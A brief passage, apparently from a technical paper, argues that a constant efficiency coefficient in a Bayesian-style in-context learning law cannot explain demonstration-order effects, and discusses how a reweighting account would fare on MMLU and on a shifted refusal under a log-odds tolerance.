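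If a model consistently updates half as much as it should, the efficiency coefficient in Arora and colleagues' law can account for the error, and the law still predicts the rest of the curve. But no constant can account for order effects, because the same demonstrations then provide different amounts of evidence in different prompts. With a tolerance of half a unit of log-odds, the reweighting account would pass on the MMLU questions and narrowly fail when the refusal moves from the start to the middle.
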